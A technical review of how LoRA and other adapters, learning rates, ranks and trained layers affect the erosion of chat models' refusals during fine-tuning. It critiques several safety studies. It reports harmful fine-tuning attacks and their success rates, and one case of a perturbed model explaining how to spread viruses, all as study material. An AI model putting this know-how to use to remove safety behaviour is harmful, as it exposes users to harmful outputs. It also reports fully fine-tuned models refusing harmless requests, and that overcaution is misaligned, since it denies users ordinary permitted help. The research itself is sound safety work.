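$$|\Delta W_{ij}| \approx \frac{\alpha}{r}\cdot\sqrt{r}\cdot 0.009\,\eta = 2 \times 2.83 \times 0.009\,\eta \approx 0.05\,\eta$$

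Full-parameter training would move the same weight by about $\eta$, so at equal learning rates LoRA's first step is roughly 20 times smaller. The difference shrinks later because $A$ also starts to change, and the product of two growing matrices grows faster than either. No single factor can therefore convert between the two methods' learning rates for a whole run, and a LoRA rate that changes the model only slightly over 50 updates may change it substantially over 5,000.

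*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using instruction and reasoning data and testing a range of learning rates for every configuration. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter fine-tuning. With each method at its own best rate, high-rank LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning reached about the same loss on small and medium datasets. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

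Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, part of its documentation, warns that people often mistakenly keep their old learning rate when they switch from full-parameter training to LoRA. In a safety study, that mistake would make LoRA appear to protect safety behaviour.

Qi and colleagues' LoRA run on Alpaca used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is equivalent to $10^{-5}$ for full-parameter training under the ten-to-one rule. That is half the rate of the full-parameter run that did about as much harm, so LoRA might be slightly worse for safety at matched rates. This evidence is weak because the rule comes from newer models trained at a constant rate with $\alpha = 32$, and the right ratio for Llama-2 could easily differ by a factor of two.

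If the LoRA run on Dolly kept the default learning rate, then by the same rule it was equivalent to full-parameter training at $2\times10^{-6}$. That is a fifth of the lowest rate Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2, so they did not test whether full-parameter training at a rate that low would have been as safe as LoRA.

Batch size also affects the comparison. Thinking Machines Lab found that, on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full-parameter training as batch size increased, and that raising the rank did not help. If Qi and colleagues had trained both models with a batch size of 128, LoRA might have looked safer partly because it had learned less.

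The same problem affects research on LoRA itself. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) notes that researchers often demonstrate improved versions of LoRA with fixed or narrowly tuned settings. It compares nine of them with ordinary LoRA across wide ranges of learning rate, batch size, rank and training duration, and concludes that ordinary LoRA may be good enough. An apparent safety advantage for either full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA could also disappear with wider tuning.

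*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for predicting how the best learning rate changes with adapter size. It also identifies a LoRA configuration whose best rate carries over to full-parameter training. An experiment using that configuration could reasonably compare the two methods at the same rate.

### Matching the methods on utility

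Even a perfect conversion between learning rates would not quite answer a developer's question. Developers fine-tune until the model does its job well enough, so they need to know which method leaves it safer at that point. Let $H_{\text{LoRA}}(u)$ be the lowest harmfulness rate that any LoRA run reaches while scoring at least $u$ on the task, and define $H_{\text{full}}(u)$ in the same way. The useful quantity is

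$$D(u) = H_{\text{LoRA}}(u) - H_{\text{full}}(u)$$

A negative value means that LoRA is safer for a developer who needs a task score of $u$. Estimating this value requires training with each method at several learning rates and measuring safety and task accuracy at several points in each run. It also requires repeated runs, because picking the safest of many noisy results biases the comparison towards the method with more attempts.

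The task score should come from held-out examples of the task itself, because a model that learns little of the task can score higher on a general test such as MT-Bench than one that learns more.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, LoRA looked far safer than full-parameter training, but the Llama model given full-parameter training on 5,000 examples had lost too much general ability to be a realistic choice. A fairer comparison would use a full-parameter model trained gently enough to remain useful, and its attack success rate (ASR) might be much lower than the 71.2% measured for that Llama model.

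LoRA's advantage is even larger in their runs on only 100 examples, where Llama's attack success rate is 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full training. But the LoRA model may have learned almost nothing in only 16 updates.

A model can learn a task through LoRA with little loss of safety. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as well as Llama-2, to summarise dialogues. With LoRA, the Llama-3 model's summarising score rose from 28.7% to 49.0%, while its attack success rate rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%. They did not train a full-parameter model on the harmless summaries, so the small loss of safety could be due to the task, the model or the adapter.

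They also trained Llama-3 on Alpaca with LoRA and found that its attack success rate rose by only about three percentage points at a suitable learning rate. A higher learning rate removed more of its safety behaviour but made the model much less useful. At least for this model, LoRA could look safe or dangerous depending on the learning rate a study used.

### Does LoRA forget less?

Losing safety behaviour is a form of forgetting, so research on how much LoRA forgets is relevant. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) describes a trade-off between learning and forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab cites it as evidence that LoRA falls behind full-parameter training on very large datasets like those used in pretraining. If LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, a developer could get the same protection from full-parameter training by stopping earlier or lowering the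 learning rate.

More direct evidence comes from the reverse case, in which researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests and check whether it loses other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained several chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $10^{-6}$ for full-parameter training, the same ten-to-one ratio.

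| Model | Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | MATH-500 accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 45.8% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full-parameter | 0.05% | 32.6% | 6.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 45.6% | 7.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 71.2% | 7.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full-parameter | 0.05% | 60.4% | 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 70.2% | 7.64 |

The Llama result is more convincing than the Qwen result. With Llama, both methods almost eliminated unsafe answers, so the models had learned the new behaviour about equally well, but only full-parameter training made the model much worse at mathematics. With Qwen, LoRA preserved more ability but also left more unsafe answers, so part of its advantage may come from learning less.

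Excessive refusal probably caused some of the loss in ability. Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. One scored 9.3% on the multiple-choice MMLU exam, where guessing would score 25% on average, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

In most layers, LoRA's weight updates were larger than those from full-parameter training. This is direct evidence against the argument that LoRA protects existing behaviour by limiting the size of the update.

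Mou and colleagues suggest instead that the direction of the update matters. They measured the overlap between the input directions that each update responds to most and those that the original weights respond to most. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-parameter fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They conclude that LoRA adds the new behaviour without interfering with the old.

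Part of that difference may come from the LoRA method itself. A LoRA update can respond only to the directions in $A$, which start out random. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016. Unless training changes $A$ substantially, the overlap will be low whatever the adapter learns, so a low value is only weak evidence that the adapter has learned directions that are especially harmless to safety.

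LoRA's advantage was also smaller for ordinary tasks, the kind that developers usually teach when they fine-tune in good faith. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 finance or coding examples, the model lost more general performance than it did from safety training, and the overlap was higher.

### Why the reverse case may not carry over

Xue and Mirzasoleiman took three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that reason at length before answering and trained them on harmful questions paired with refusals. They then tested the models on mathematics, science and coding. Full-parameter training made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning close to its original level.

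Both methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which biases the comparison towards finding LoRA gentler, although the LoRA runs had twice as many epochs. In comparisons after every epoch, some LoRA models became as safe as the fully fine-tuned models and still reasoned better, so too little training can't fully explain their advantage.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn readers not to confuse this result with the effect of fine-tuning an already safe model for a useful task. Their theory explains why the two might differ. They analyse a simple linear model that has one skill and then learns another through a rank-$r$ update. If the new skill needs rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and the update has at least that much, the damage to the old skill is at most

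$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

plus a term that becomes negligible when the data contain little noise. $C$ is the loss of a model that has lost the old skill completely, and $d_{\text{old}}$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread across. The damage arises because the new data contain faint noise along the old skill's directions. Training can reduce its loss slightly by making the model ignore those directions, and it uses any spare rank to do so.

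Reasoning is a complex skill and presumably involves many directions, so its $d_{\text{old}}$ is large and the damage is small. Refusal seems to need few directions, so a low-rank update can teach it. In benign fine-tuning, however, refusal is the old skill, and its $d_{\text{old}}$ is small, so even a little spare rank could erase much of it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a lower bound on the damage, which uses the old skill's full rank in place of $d_{\text{old}}$. In their model, therefore, an update with spare rank does damage a narrow skill.

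This prediction is only suggestive, because the linear model trains until its loss can fall no further, whereas real fine-tuning usually stops much sooner. A chat model's refusals may also be less separate from its other skills than the theory assumes. Still, in a small test on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following. The theory had predicted this, because following simple instructions probably involves fewer directions than reasoning does. The model was also much smaller than the other three, which could have contributed to the result.

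## LoRA rank, target layers and other adapter types

The largest comparison of adapters found that LoRA and IA3 preserved safety behaviour better than methods that add trainable vectors to the prompt. Much of this difference may come from learning rates and starting values that suited some adapters better than others. Higher LoRA ranks have had mixed effects in language models. Leaving some layers untrained does not reliably preserve refusals.

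### What each adapter changes

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets each token draw on earlier ones. It uses weight matrices to compute three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It then mixes the earlier tokens' values based on how their keys compare with the current token's query. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token separately. LoRA freezes all the original weights and adds low-rank updates to some of the layers' weight matrices. The five adapters below also freeze the original weights but work differently.

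IA3 rescales signals inside the model. Where a layer would normally compute $Wx$, it computes

$$y = l \odot (Wx)$$

where $l$ is a trainable vector and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. IA3 can strengthen or weaken each number in a signal but can't combine the numbers in new ways. It usually rescales keys, values and a signal in the feed-forward part.

Prompt-tuning places trainable vectors, called virtual tokens, in front of the user's text. The model processes them like words, but they need not match any real word. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, 20 virtual tokens add 81,920 trainable numbers. P-tuning also uses virtual tokens, but trains a small extra network to produce them.

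Prefix-tuning adds trainable keys and values to every attention layer, so it influences each layer directly, not only through the input. LLaMA-Adapter adds trainable prompt vectors to the upper layers and multiplies their contribution by a trainable gate that starts at zero.

Before training, a model with a LoRA, IA3 or LLaMA-Adapter adapter behaves exactly like the original model. Prompt-tuning, P-tuning and prefix-tuning usually change the model's behaviour even before training, because the vectors they add affect its answers.

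### Four adapters on four model families

Taraghi and colleagues chose methods that developers share on Hugging Face. Besides the many LoRA adapters, they counted 640 for prompt-tuning, 448 for P-tuning and 100 for IA3. They then used all four methods to fine-tune chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, in six settings:

| Training method | Dataset | Learning rate | Epochs |
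|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraChat | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 |
| Supervised | UltraFeedback | $10^{-3}$ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | $10^{-3}$ | 5 |

Supervised training is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a form of preference tuning. Both datasets contain general conversations, and the researchers took about 20,800 training examples from each. They ran every combination three times, except those using DPO on Gemma, which technical problems prevented. This produced 264 models, of which they analysed 235.

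The safety score is the percentage of answers to the 330 HEx-PHI prompts that Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier, marked safe. Fine-tuning lowered the score by an average of 2.6 points across all the models, which was not statistically significant, but the change differed greatly between methods and model families.

IA3 raised safety slightly but significantly and gave the most consistent results. LoRA also raised it on average, but not significantly ($p = 0.059$). Prompt-tuning and P-tuning lowered it significantly. P-tuning reduced average safety in all 11 HEx-PHI categories and prompt-tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six.

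| Original model | Safety score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9% | Little change with any method |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1% | Significant average fall, with declines in all 11 categories |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | Slight average rise |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | Often rose with LoRA and IA3, fell sharply with P-tuning |

The average safety gains from LoRA and IA3 are weak evidence of whether these methods preserve safety training, because the gains came mostly from Mistral. Its developers describe no safety training for it, so it had plenty of room to improve. In the other three model families, LoRA and IA3 left safety close to where it started. Gemma's overall decline came mainly from the prompt-based methods.

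Gemma's average also leaves out DPO, which gave much more consistent safety scores than supervised training. But Gemma still did significantly worse than Qwen in matching settings. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Gemma's safety behaviour may depend more on its first and last layers, which could make it easier to disrupt.

Safety fell significantly overall in a second set of 96 models, which were trained on the programming dataset CodeAlpaca. LoRA and IA3 again usually changed safety less than the prompt-based methods. This set used only supervised training at the lower learning rate, for one or five epochs.

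The researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 answers from models trained on UltraFeedback for five epochs at the lower rate:

| Method | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| IA3 | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompt-tuning | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| P-tuning | 34.1% | 32.5% |

Llama Guard and GPT-4.1 ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to be an artifact of Llama Guard's judgments. But GPT-4.1 did not judge the original models, so this check can't confirm that LoRA or IA3 made them safer.

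### Why learning rate and epochs seemed not to matter

Neither raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ nor training for five epochs instead of one made a significant difference to overall safety in this study. The epoch result is less surprising, since extra epochs on large harmless datasets often add little harm in other experiments. It comes only from supervised runs on UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate.

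The learning-rate result conflicts with the experiments by Qi, Kim, Wang and their colleagues, in which higher rates did more damage. The higher rate did change the models in other ways, such as lowering accuracy on social-bias test questions whose right answer was "unknown".

Gains and losses in safety may have cancelled out. For example, if a higher learning rate made Mistral safer with LoRA but less safe with P-tuning, the average change could stay near zero even if both effects doubled. The researchers tested whether safety shifted in a consistent direction across methods and models, so they could have missed a setting that made changes larger in both directions. Testing the learning rate separately for each method, or comparing the absolute sizes of the changes, would address this.

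Excluding models could also have hidden an effect. The researchers dropped ten models that produced invalid probabilities, including six of the 36 DPO runs at the higher learning rate. Most of the others involved particular combinations of model, method and dataset. They then removed 19 models whose conversation scores had fallen unusually far.

Excluding broken models can change the measured safety loss. For example, if 10 of 12 runs at a high learning rate lose 2 points of safety and the other two break down and lose 30, the average loss is 6.7 points with the broken models and 2 without them. Excluding them could also raise the measured loss, because a judge may mark incoherent answers as safe. Leaving out unusable models makes sense for a developer who would never release one. The remaining comparison then shows how learning rate affects safety when training succeeds, but it doesn't measure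 how often training fails.

Most of the exclusions for low utility had little to do with a high learning rate. Thirteen of the 19 excluded models were Llama models trained with prompt-tuning. Only six of the 18 Llama prompt-tuning runs used the higher rate, so at least seven of those 13 used the lower one. Two more of the 18 runs failed outright, leaving at most three, so there is little evidence that Llama is stable under prompt-tuning.

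Removing outliers probably hid more than a third of the safety loss from prompt-tuning at the setting used for the second-judge check, though this is a rough estimate. The check seems to include every run at that setting. Llama Guard marked 28.8% of the prompt-tuning answers unsafe, against an average of 18.7% for the original models, a loss of 10.1 points. The researchers' figure for the same setting, after removing outliers, is 6.3 points. For the other three methods, the two calculations agree to within 0.2 points.

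### One learning rate for very different adapters

The researchers used the same two learning rates for all four methods, although different adapters often need very different rates. Qi and colleagues followed the recommended rates of $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $10^{-2}$ for both prefix-tuning and LLaMA-Adapter. A rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ is one-fifth of that LoRA rate and 1/500 of the prefix-tuning rate. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning differ from prefix-tuning, but they also tend to need high rates.

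At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, prompt-tuning may barely have trained its virtual tokens. Taraghi and colleagues kept the default adapter settings in Hugging Face's library, which normally starts each virtual token as a vector of random numbers of typical size 1, far larger than the numbers in Llama's own word vectors. With an assumed batch size of 8, five epochs take about 13,000 updates. Each number could then move by at most 0.26, or half that if the learning rate decayed linearly to zero. After one epoch, the limit would be about 0.05.

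The trained prompts could therefore have been mostly random noise. This would explain why so many Llama models became useless even at the lower learning rate. It would also mean that some of the safety loss came from putting noise in front of every question, rather than from anything the model learned from harmless conversations. Taraghi and colleagues recommend testing other starting values.

The small adapters may also have hidden an effect of learning rate. IA3 has few parameters and starts out equivalent to the original model, so a low rate might change the model very little. LoRA used rank 4, and the conversation scores of the LoRA models did not differ significantly from those of the original models. If the adapters learned little, it is unsurprising that safety scores stayed stable. This argument is weaker at $10^{-3}$, which is a high rate for LoRA, so separate LoRA results for each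 learning rate would be especially useful.

When Qi and colleagues gave each method its recommended learning rate, most of the differences disappeared. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch. All the runs in this table used a batch size of 16:

| Method | Learning rate | Fully harmful answers | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 2.18 |
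| Prefix-tuning | $10^{-2}$ | 24.8% | 2.20 |
| LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 25.2% | 2.18 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | $10^{-2}$ | 26.4% | 2.38 |

The highest and lowest harmfulness rates differ by only nine answers out of 330. Like LoRA, both prefix-tuning and LLaMA-Adapter look clearly worse than full-parameter training only when compared with the main full-parameter run, which used a larger batch. Without utility scores, it is unclear whether the models learned the Alpaca data equally well under all four methods.

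The methods differed much more in deliberate attacks. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 80.6% with LoRA, 67.6% with LLaMA-Adapter and 42.4% with prefix-tuning. With the ten persona examples, the rates were 67.3%, 13.9% and 0%, in the same order. Models seem to learn less from so few examples with prefix-tuning, but an adapter that makes an attack harder may still allow as much safety loss as LoRA over a full epoch of harmless data.

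### Rank and prompt length

A higher rank gives LoRA more independent directions in which to change a matrix. This could allow more damage to safety behaviour, but it could also help the adapter learn its task with less disruption. Taraghi and colleagues tested three ranks on all four model families, using supervised training on UltraFeedback for five epochs at $2\times10^{-5}$. They also varied the number of virtual tokens in the prompt-based methods. The table gives the average change in safety score in percentage points, and positive numbers mean the model became safer.

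| Method | Smallest size | Middle size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-tuning (20, 50, 100 tokens) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning (20, 50, 100 tokens) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Higher LoRA ranks went with slightly safer models. But the researchers kept $\alpha$ at 16, so raising the rank also reduced the factor $\alpha/r$ that scales the update. As worked out earlier for LoRA's first training step, the typical change to a weight is proportional to

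$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\sqrt{r} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}$$

The first update at rank 16 is therefore about half as large as at rank 4. The experiment shows the effect of changing only the rank setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of available directions.

P-tuning's effect on safety depended on the number of virtual tokens, which undermines the general claim that prompt-based methods reduce safety. With 20 tokens, it was the worst method tested, but with 50 or 100 it did slightly better than IA3, which raised safety by about one point. Taraghi and colleagues say that adapter size did not reverse their broad conclusions, and with more tokens P-tuning still lowered accuracy on the bias test.

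In prompt-tuning, longer prompts appear to reduce safety steadily more. This pattern also depends on the exclusions, because the figure for 20 tokens leaves out low-utility models. When all the runs are included, the estimated safety loss with 20 tokens is 10.1 points, which is larger than the loss with 50.

None of the differences in safety between sizes was statistically significant, but the tests had little power with only four model families. The researchers compared two sizes at a time with a Wilcoxon test. With four families, the smallest two-sided $p$-value this test can give is 0.125, so no comparison could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, even if all four families had changed in the same direction.

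### LoRA variants

Several variants of LoRA are designed to learn tasks better. DoRA splits each original weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, then trains the magnitude directly and the direction through a LoRA update. PiSSA initialises the two LoRA matrices from the strongest components of the original weight matrix and freezes the rest. The model initially behaves like the original, but training immediately changes the components that most influenced the matrix's output.

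Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, compared these variants with ordinary LoRA. They trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 16. They tested the models on 30% of the AdvBench prompts (about 156) and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers at rank 16, then at rank 32.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
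|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | 23.7%, 25.3% | 31.7%, 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | 18.8%, 16.7% | 17.4%, 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 10.1%, 9.4% | 13.8%, 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | 64.5%, 66.7% | 83.3%, 86.9% |

Raising the rank from 16 to 32 had no consistent effect with LoRA or DoRA. With LoRA, one model became more harmful and three became less harmful. With DoRA, two became more harmful and two less. With PiSSA, all four models became more harmful, but only by 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Most of these changes could be due to chance because there were so few test prompts.

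PiSSA was more harmful than ordinary LoRA in all eight comparisons. One possible reason is that neither of its matrices starts at zero, so the same learning rate can cause larger changes early in training. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each variant and match the models on utility.

Utility matters in the rank comparison as well. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 commonsense reasoning examples. As rank rose from 16 to 32 to 64, average task accuracy rose with all three methods:

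| Method | Accuracy at ranks 16, 32, 64 | Harmful rate at ranks 16, 32, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59.2%, 60.5%, 62.8% | 7.8%, 5.8%, 8.5% |
| DoRA | 61.3%, 61.9%, 63.5% | 2.9%, 7.8%, 9.4% |
| PiSSA | 61.2%, 61.9%, 65.9% | 5.8%, 9.4%, 10.1% |

With DoRA and PiSSA, harm and accuracy both rose with rank, so choosing a lower rank would avoid some harm but make the model less accurate. But ordinary LoRA was more accurate at rank 64 than at rank 16, with almost the same harmful rate.

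Li and colleagues' own variant, SaLoRA, changes which directions the adapter can affect. They ran harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and found the 32 directions in which each adapted layer responded most strongly. If the columns of $U$ hold those directions, a fixed matrix removes them from the adapter's output:

$$C = I - UU^\top$$

The adapter adds $CBA$ to the weight matrix instead of $BA$, with a correction so that training starts from the original model. The starting values of $A$ and $B$ are also chosen to suit the task.

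On Alpaca, SaLoRA kept the harmful rate between 1.4% and 4.4% for the three Llama models at both ranks. On the commonsense tasks at rank 64, its harmful rate was 0.7% and its accuracy was 65.7%, almost matching PiSSA's 65.9%. This suggests that which directions an adapter can change may matter more than how many it can change. However, the test favours SaLoRA because the researchers built $C$ from the other 70% of AdvBench, whose prompts resemble the test prompts.

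### A clearer rank effect in image generators

Rank had a more consistent effect in Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, but their experiments were on image generators, not language models. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified to avoid unsafe images. They then fine-tuned these on ordinary captioned photographs, using LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16. They measured robustness as

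$$R = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the change in a harmfulness score from 0 to 100. Robustness fell with each increase in rank, for all four safety methods and all three versions of Stable Diffusion.

The robustness formula makes small changes in harmfulness look large. A value of 0.5 means no change, and anything higher means the model became safer. For ESD, one of the safety methods, robustness on the oldest version fell from 0.981 at rank 4 to 0.867 at rank 16. These values mean that fine-tuning lowered harmfulness by 3.9 points at rank 4 and by 1.9 at rank 16. With AdvUnlearn, another method, harmfulness rose by 1.4 points at rank 4 and 2.7 at rank 16. Rank 16 was less safe than rank 4 with both methods, but only by about one to two points.

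It is unclear whether language models would behave the same way, because the image models' safety methods suppress specific visual content, whereas a chat model must recognise and refuse harmful requests.

### Which layers to train

LoRA users also choose which matrices receive an adapter. Many adapt only the query and value matrices, while others adapt every matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers. If refusals depend mostly on certain weights, not adapting those weights might help preserve the refusals.

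*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour in the models it studied depends largely on feed-forward weights, especially in the middle of the network. In all six of its searches, layers 8 to 11 were the first feed-forward block selected.

But adapting only the attention matrices doesn't necessarily protect refusals. In Hsu and colleagues' attack on Llama-2, LoRA trained just two attention matrices per layer and left all the feed-forward weights frozen, yet the model lost almost all its refusals. The frozen weights may have computed the same function as before, but on inputs that the attention layers had changed, or later layers may have overridden the result. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the lower layers could help when a few harmful examples had slipped into the training data, but not when there were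 a hundred.

There is less direct evidence for harmless data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained with ranks 16 and 64, and adapted either the query and value matrices or all linear layers, but their main results average over these choices. Taraghi and colleagues switched one of the signals that IA3 rescales from queries to keys, and average safety rose by about 0.9 points instead of 1.0. Switching one signal is too narrow a test to show much about adapting whole groups of layers.

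Alam and colleagues tested 11 safety methods for image generators by training either all parameters or only the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. Seven of the methods were less robust when only those layers were trained, even though that training ran for fewer epochs. There are few of these layers, but they control how the model interprets a prompt, so changing them can affect safety as much as changing the whole network.

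## Whether distance from the original weights explains the effects

Distance from the original weights explains part of how training settings affect safety. Moving a fine-tuned model's weights back towards the original can restore its refusals, but updates of similar size can weaken safety by very different amounts depending on their direction.

### The argument from distance

Kim and colleagues explain their results by distance. Their argument has three premises:

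1. Safety behaviour survives only near the original weights.
2. Utility survives further out, so a model can be useful and unsafe at once.
3. High learning rates and small batches carry the model further.

If all three hold, gentler settings protect safety by keeping the model close to its original weights. Other methods of keeping it close should then protect safety too, even at an unchanged learning rate, so the explanation can be tested.

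### The safety basin

The first premise comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, who changed a model's weights at random and watched when it stopped refusing. They measured

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d})$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $\hat{d}$ is a random direction and $S$ is the attack success rate (ASR). They scaled the direction so that, in each layer, it had the same overall length as the layer's own weights. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 therefore moves every layer by 10% of its length.

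In all four chat models tested (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B), safety stayed near its original level for small changes to the weights, then collapsed almost in a single step. Safety was scored by keywords in the answers to 80 AdvBench prompts. The safety basin, which is the region before the collapse, had a similar shape when Llama Guard 2 judged the answers, and it was wider for Llama-2-13B than for Llama-2-7B.

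The second premise also gets some support. Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually along a random direction, and its text stayed fluent until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction. The sample answers are less consistent. At $\alpha = -0.25$, Llama-2 gave guidelines for spreading computer viruses and still solved a simple sum. At $\alpha = +0.25$, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request and failed the sum. On that side of the basin, safety lasted longer than ability, though one pair of prompts is weak evidence.

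Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, which moved the model out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing. The second run processed four times as many examples, counting repeats, so the weights had more opportunity to move. The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than the amount of training.

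### Noise, distance and merging

Kim and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they added random noise to every weight. At a standard deviation of 0.004, safety had disappeared while the utility score was falling only slowly.

The measures may explain part of that contrast. A refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so the outcome can change for many prompts within a narrow range of noise, while MT-Bench averages grades from 1 to 10 and falls more smoothly.

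The noise test also suggests that distance may not fully explain the effects, since a short move in a harmful direction can evidently do as much damage as a much longer random one. In Qi and colleagues' attack with ten harmful examples, Llama-2 received five updates at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, so each weight could move by at most about 0.00025. When Peng and colleagues repeated the attack with the same training settings, 85.2% of the AdvBench prompts succeeded, as measured by keyword matching. Noise of 0.004 moves a typical weight at least 16 times as far.

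In the second test, Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuned models and found that those further from the original had higher ASRs. They don't define the distance or give the strength of the correlation. A higher learning rate would raise both distance and ASR, so the correlation can't show that distance itself raises ASR.

The third test is better because it changes distance while holding direction fixed. They blended the original weights $\theta_0$ back into a fine-tuned model $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

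$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{ft}} + w\,\theta_0$$

At $w = 0.5$ the merged model lies halfway between the original and fine-tuned models. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell to under 3%, if that is what the paper's phrase "reduced ASR by less than 3%" means, and utility stayed fairly steady. Along this path, going half as far was much safer. The test doesn't show that two models at the same distance along different paths are equally safe.

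### Methods that should limit movement

Kim and colleagues also tried several changes to training while keeping the default learning rate. The table gives keyword ASRs on AdvBench for Llama-2, followed by MT-Bench scores.

| Method | Dolly: ASR | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.62% | not given | not given | not given |
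| L2 penalty | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |
| Moving average of weights | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |
| A-GEM | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |

Clipping sounds like a limit on movement, but because AdamW rescales gradients anyway, it matters mainly when a few batches have unusually large ones.

With AdamW's usual constants, a batch with an unusually large gradient can move a weight by about three times the learning rate in one step. The squared gradient then stays in the running average $V$ and makes later steps smaller. Clipping that batch's gradient may therefore change where the weights end up without keeping them closer to the original weights. Kim and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved in the clipped run, so that run is weak evidence for their explanation.

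### Why the L2 penalty did so little

An L2 penalty is the most direct test of distance. It comes from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. (*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats safety loss as forgetting and adapts several methods from that field.) In the version that Kim and colleagues cite, the penalty grows with the squared distance from the starting weights:

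$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

On Dolly it cut the number of compliant answers from 83 to 75, which could easily be chance, and on Alpaca it made no difference. If the loss of safety behaviour depends on distance from the original weights, these results need explaining.

The penalty may have been too weak. Kim and colleagues don't report its strength or how far the penalised models moved from the original weights. The lower MT-Bench scores suggest the penalty had some effect, but the paper's two scores for default training on Dolly differ from each other by almost as much, so the drop could be noise.

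AdamW may also have weakened the penalty. The optimiser adds the penalty's gradient, $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)$, to the task gradient before rescaling the total, so the penalty barely affects the update where the task gradient is large. Loshchilov and Hutter separated weight decay from the loss because of this kind of interaction.

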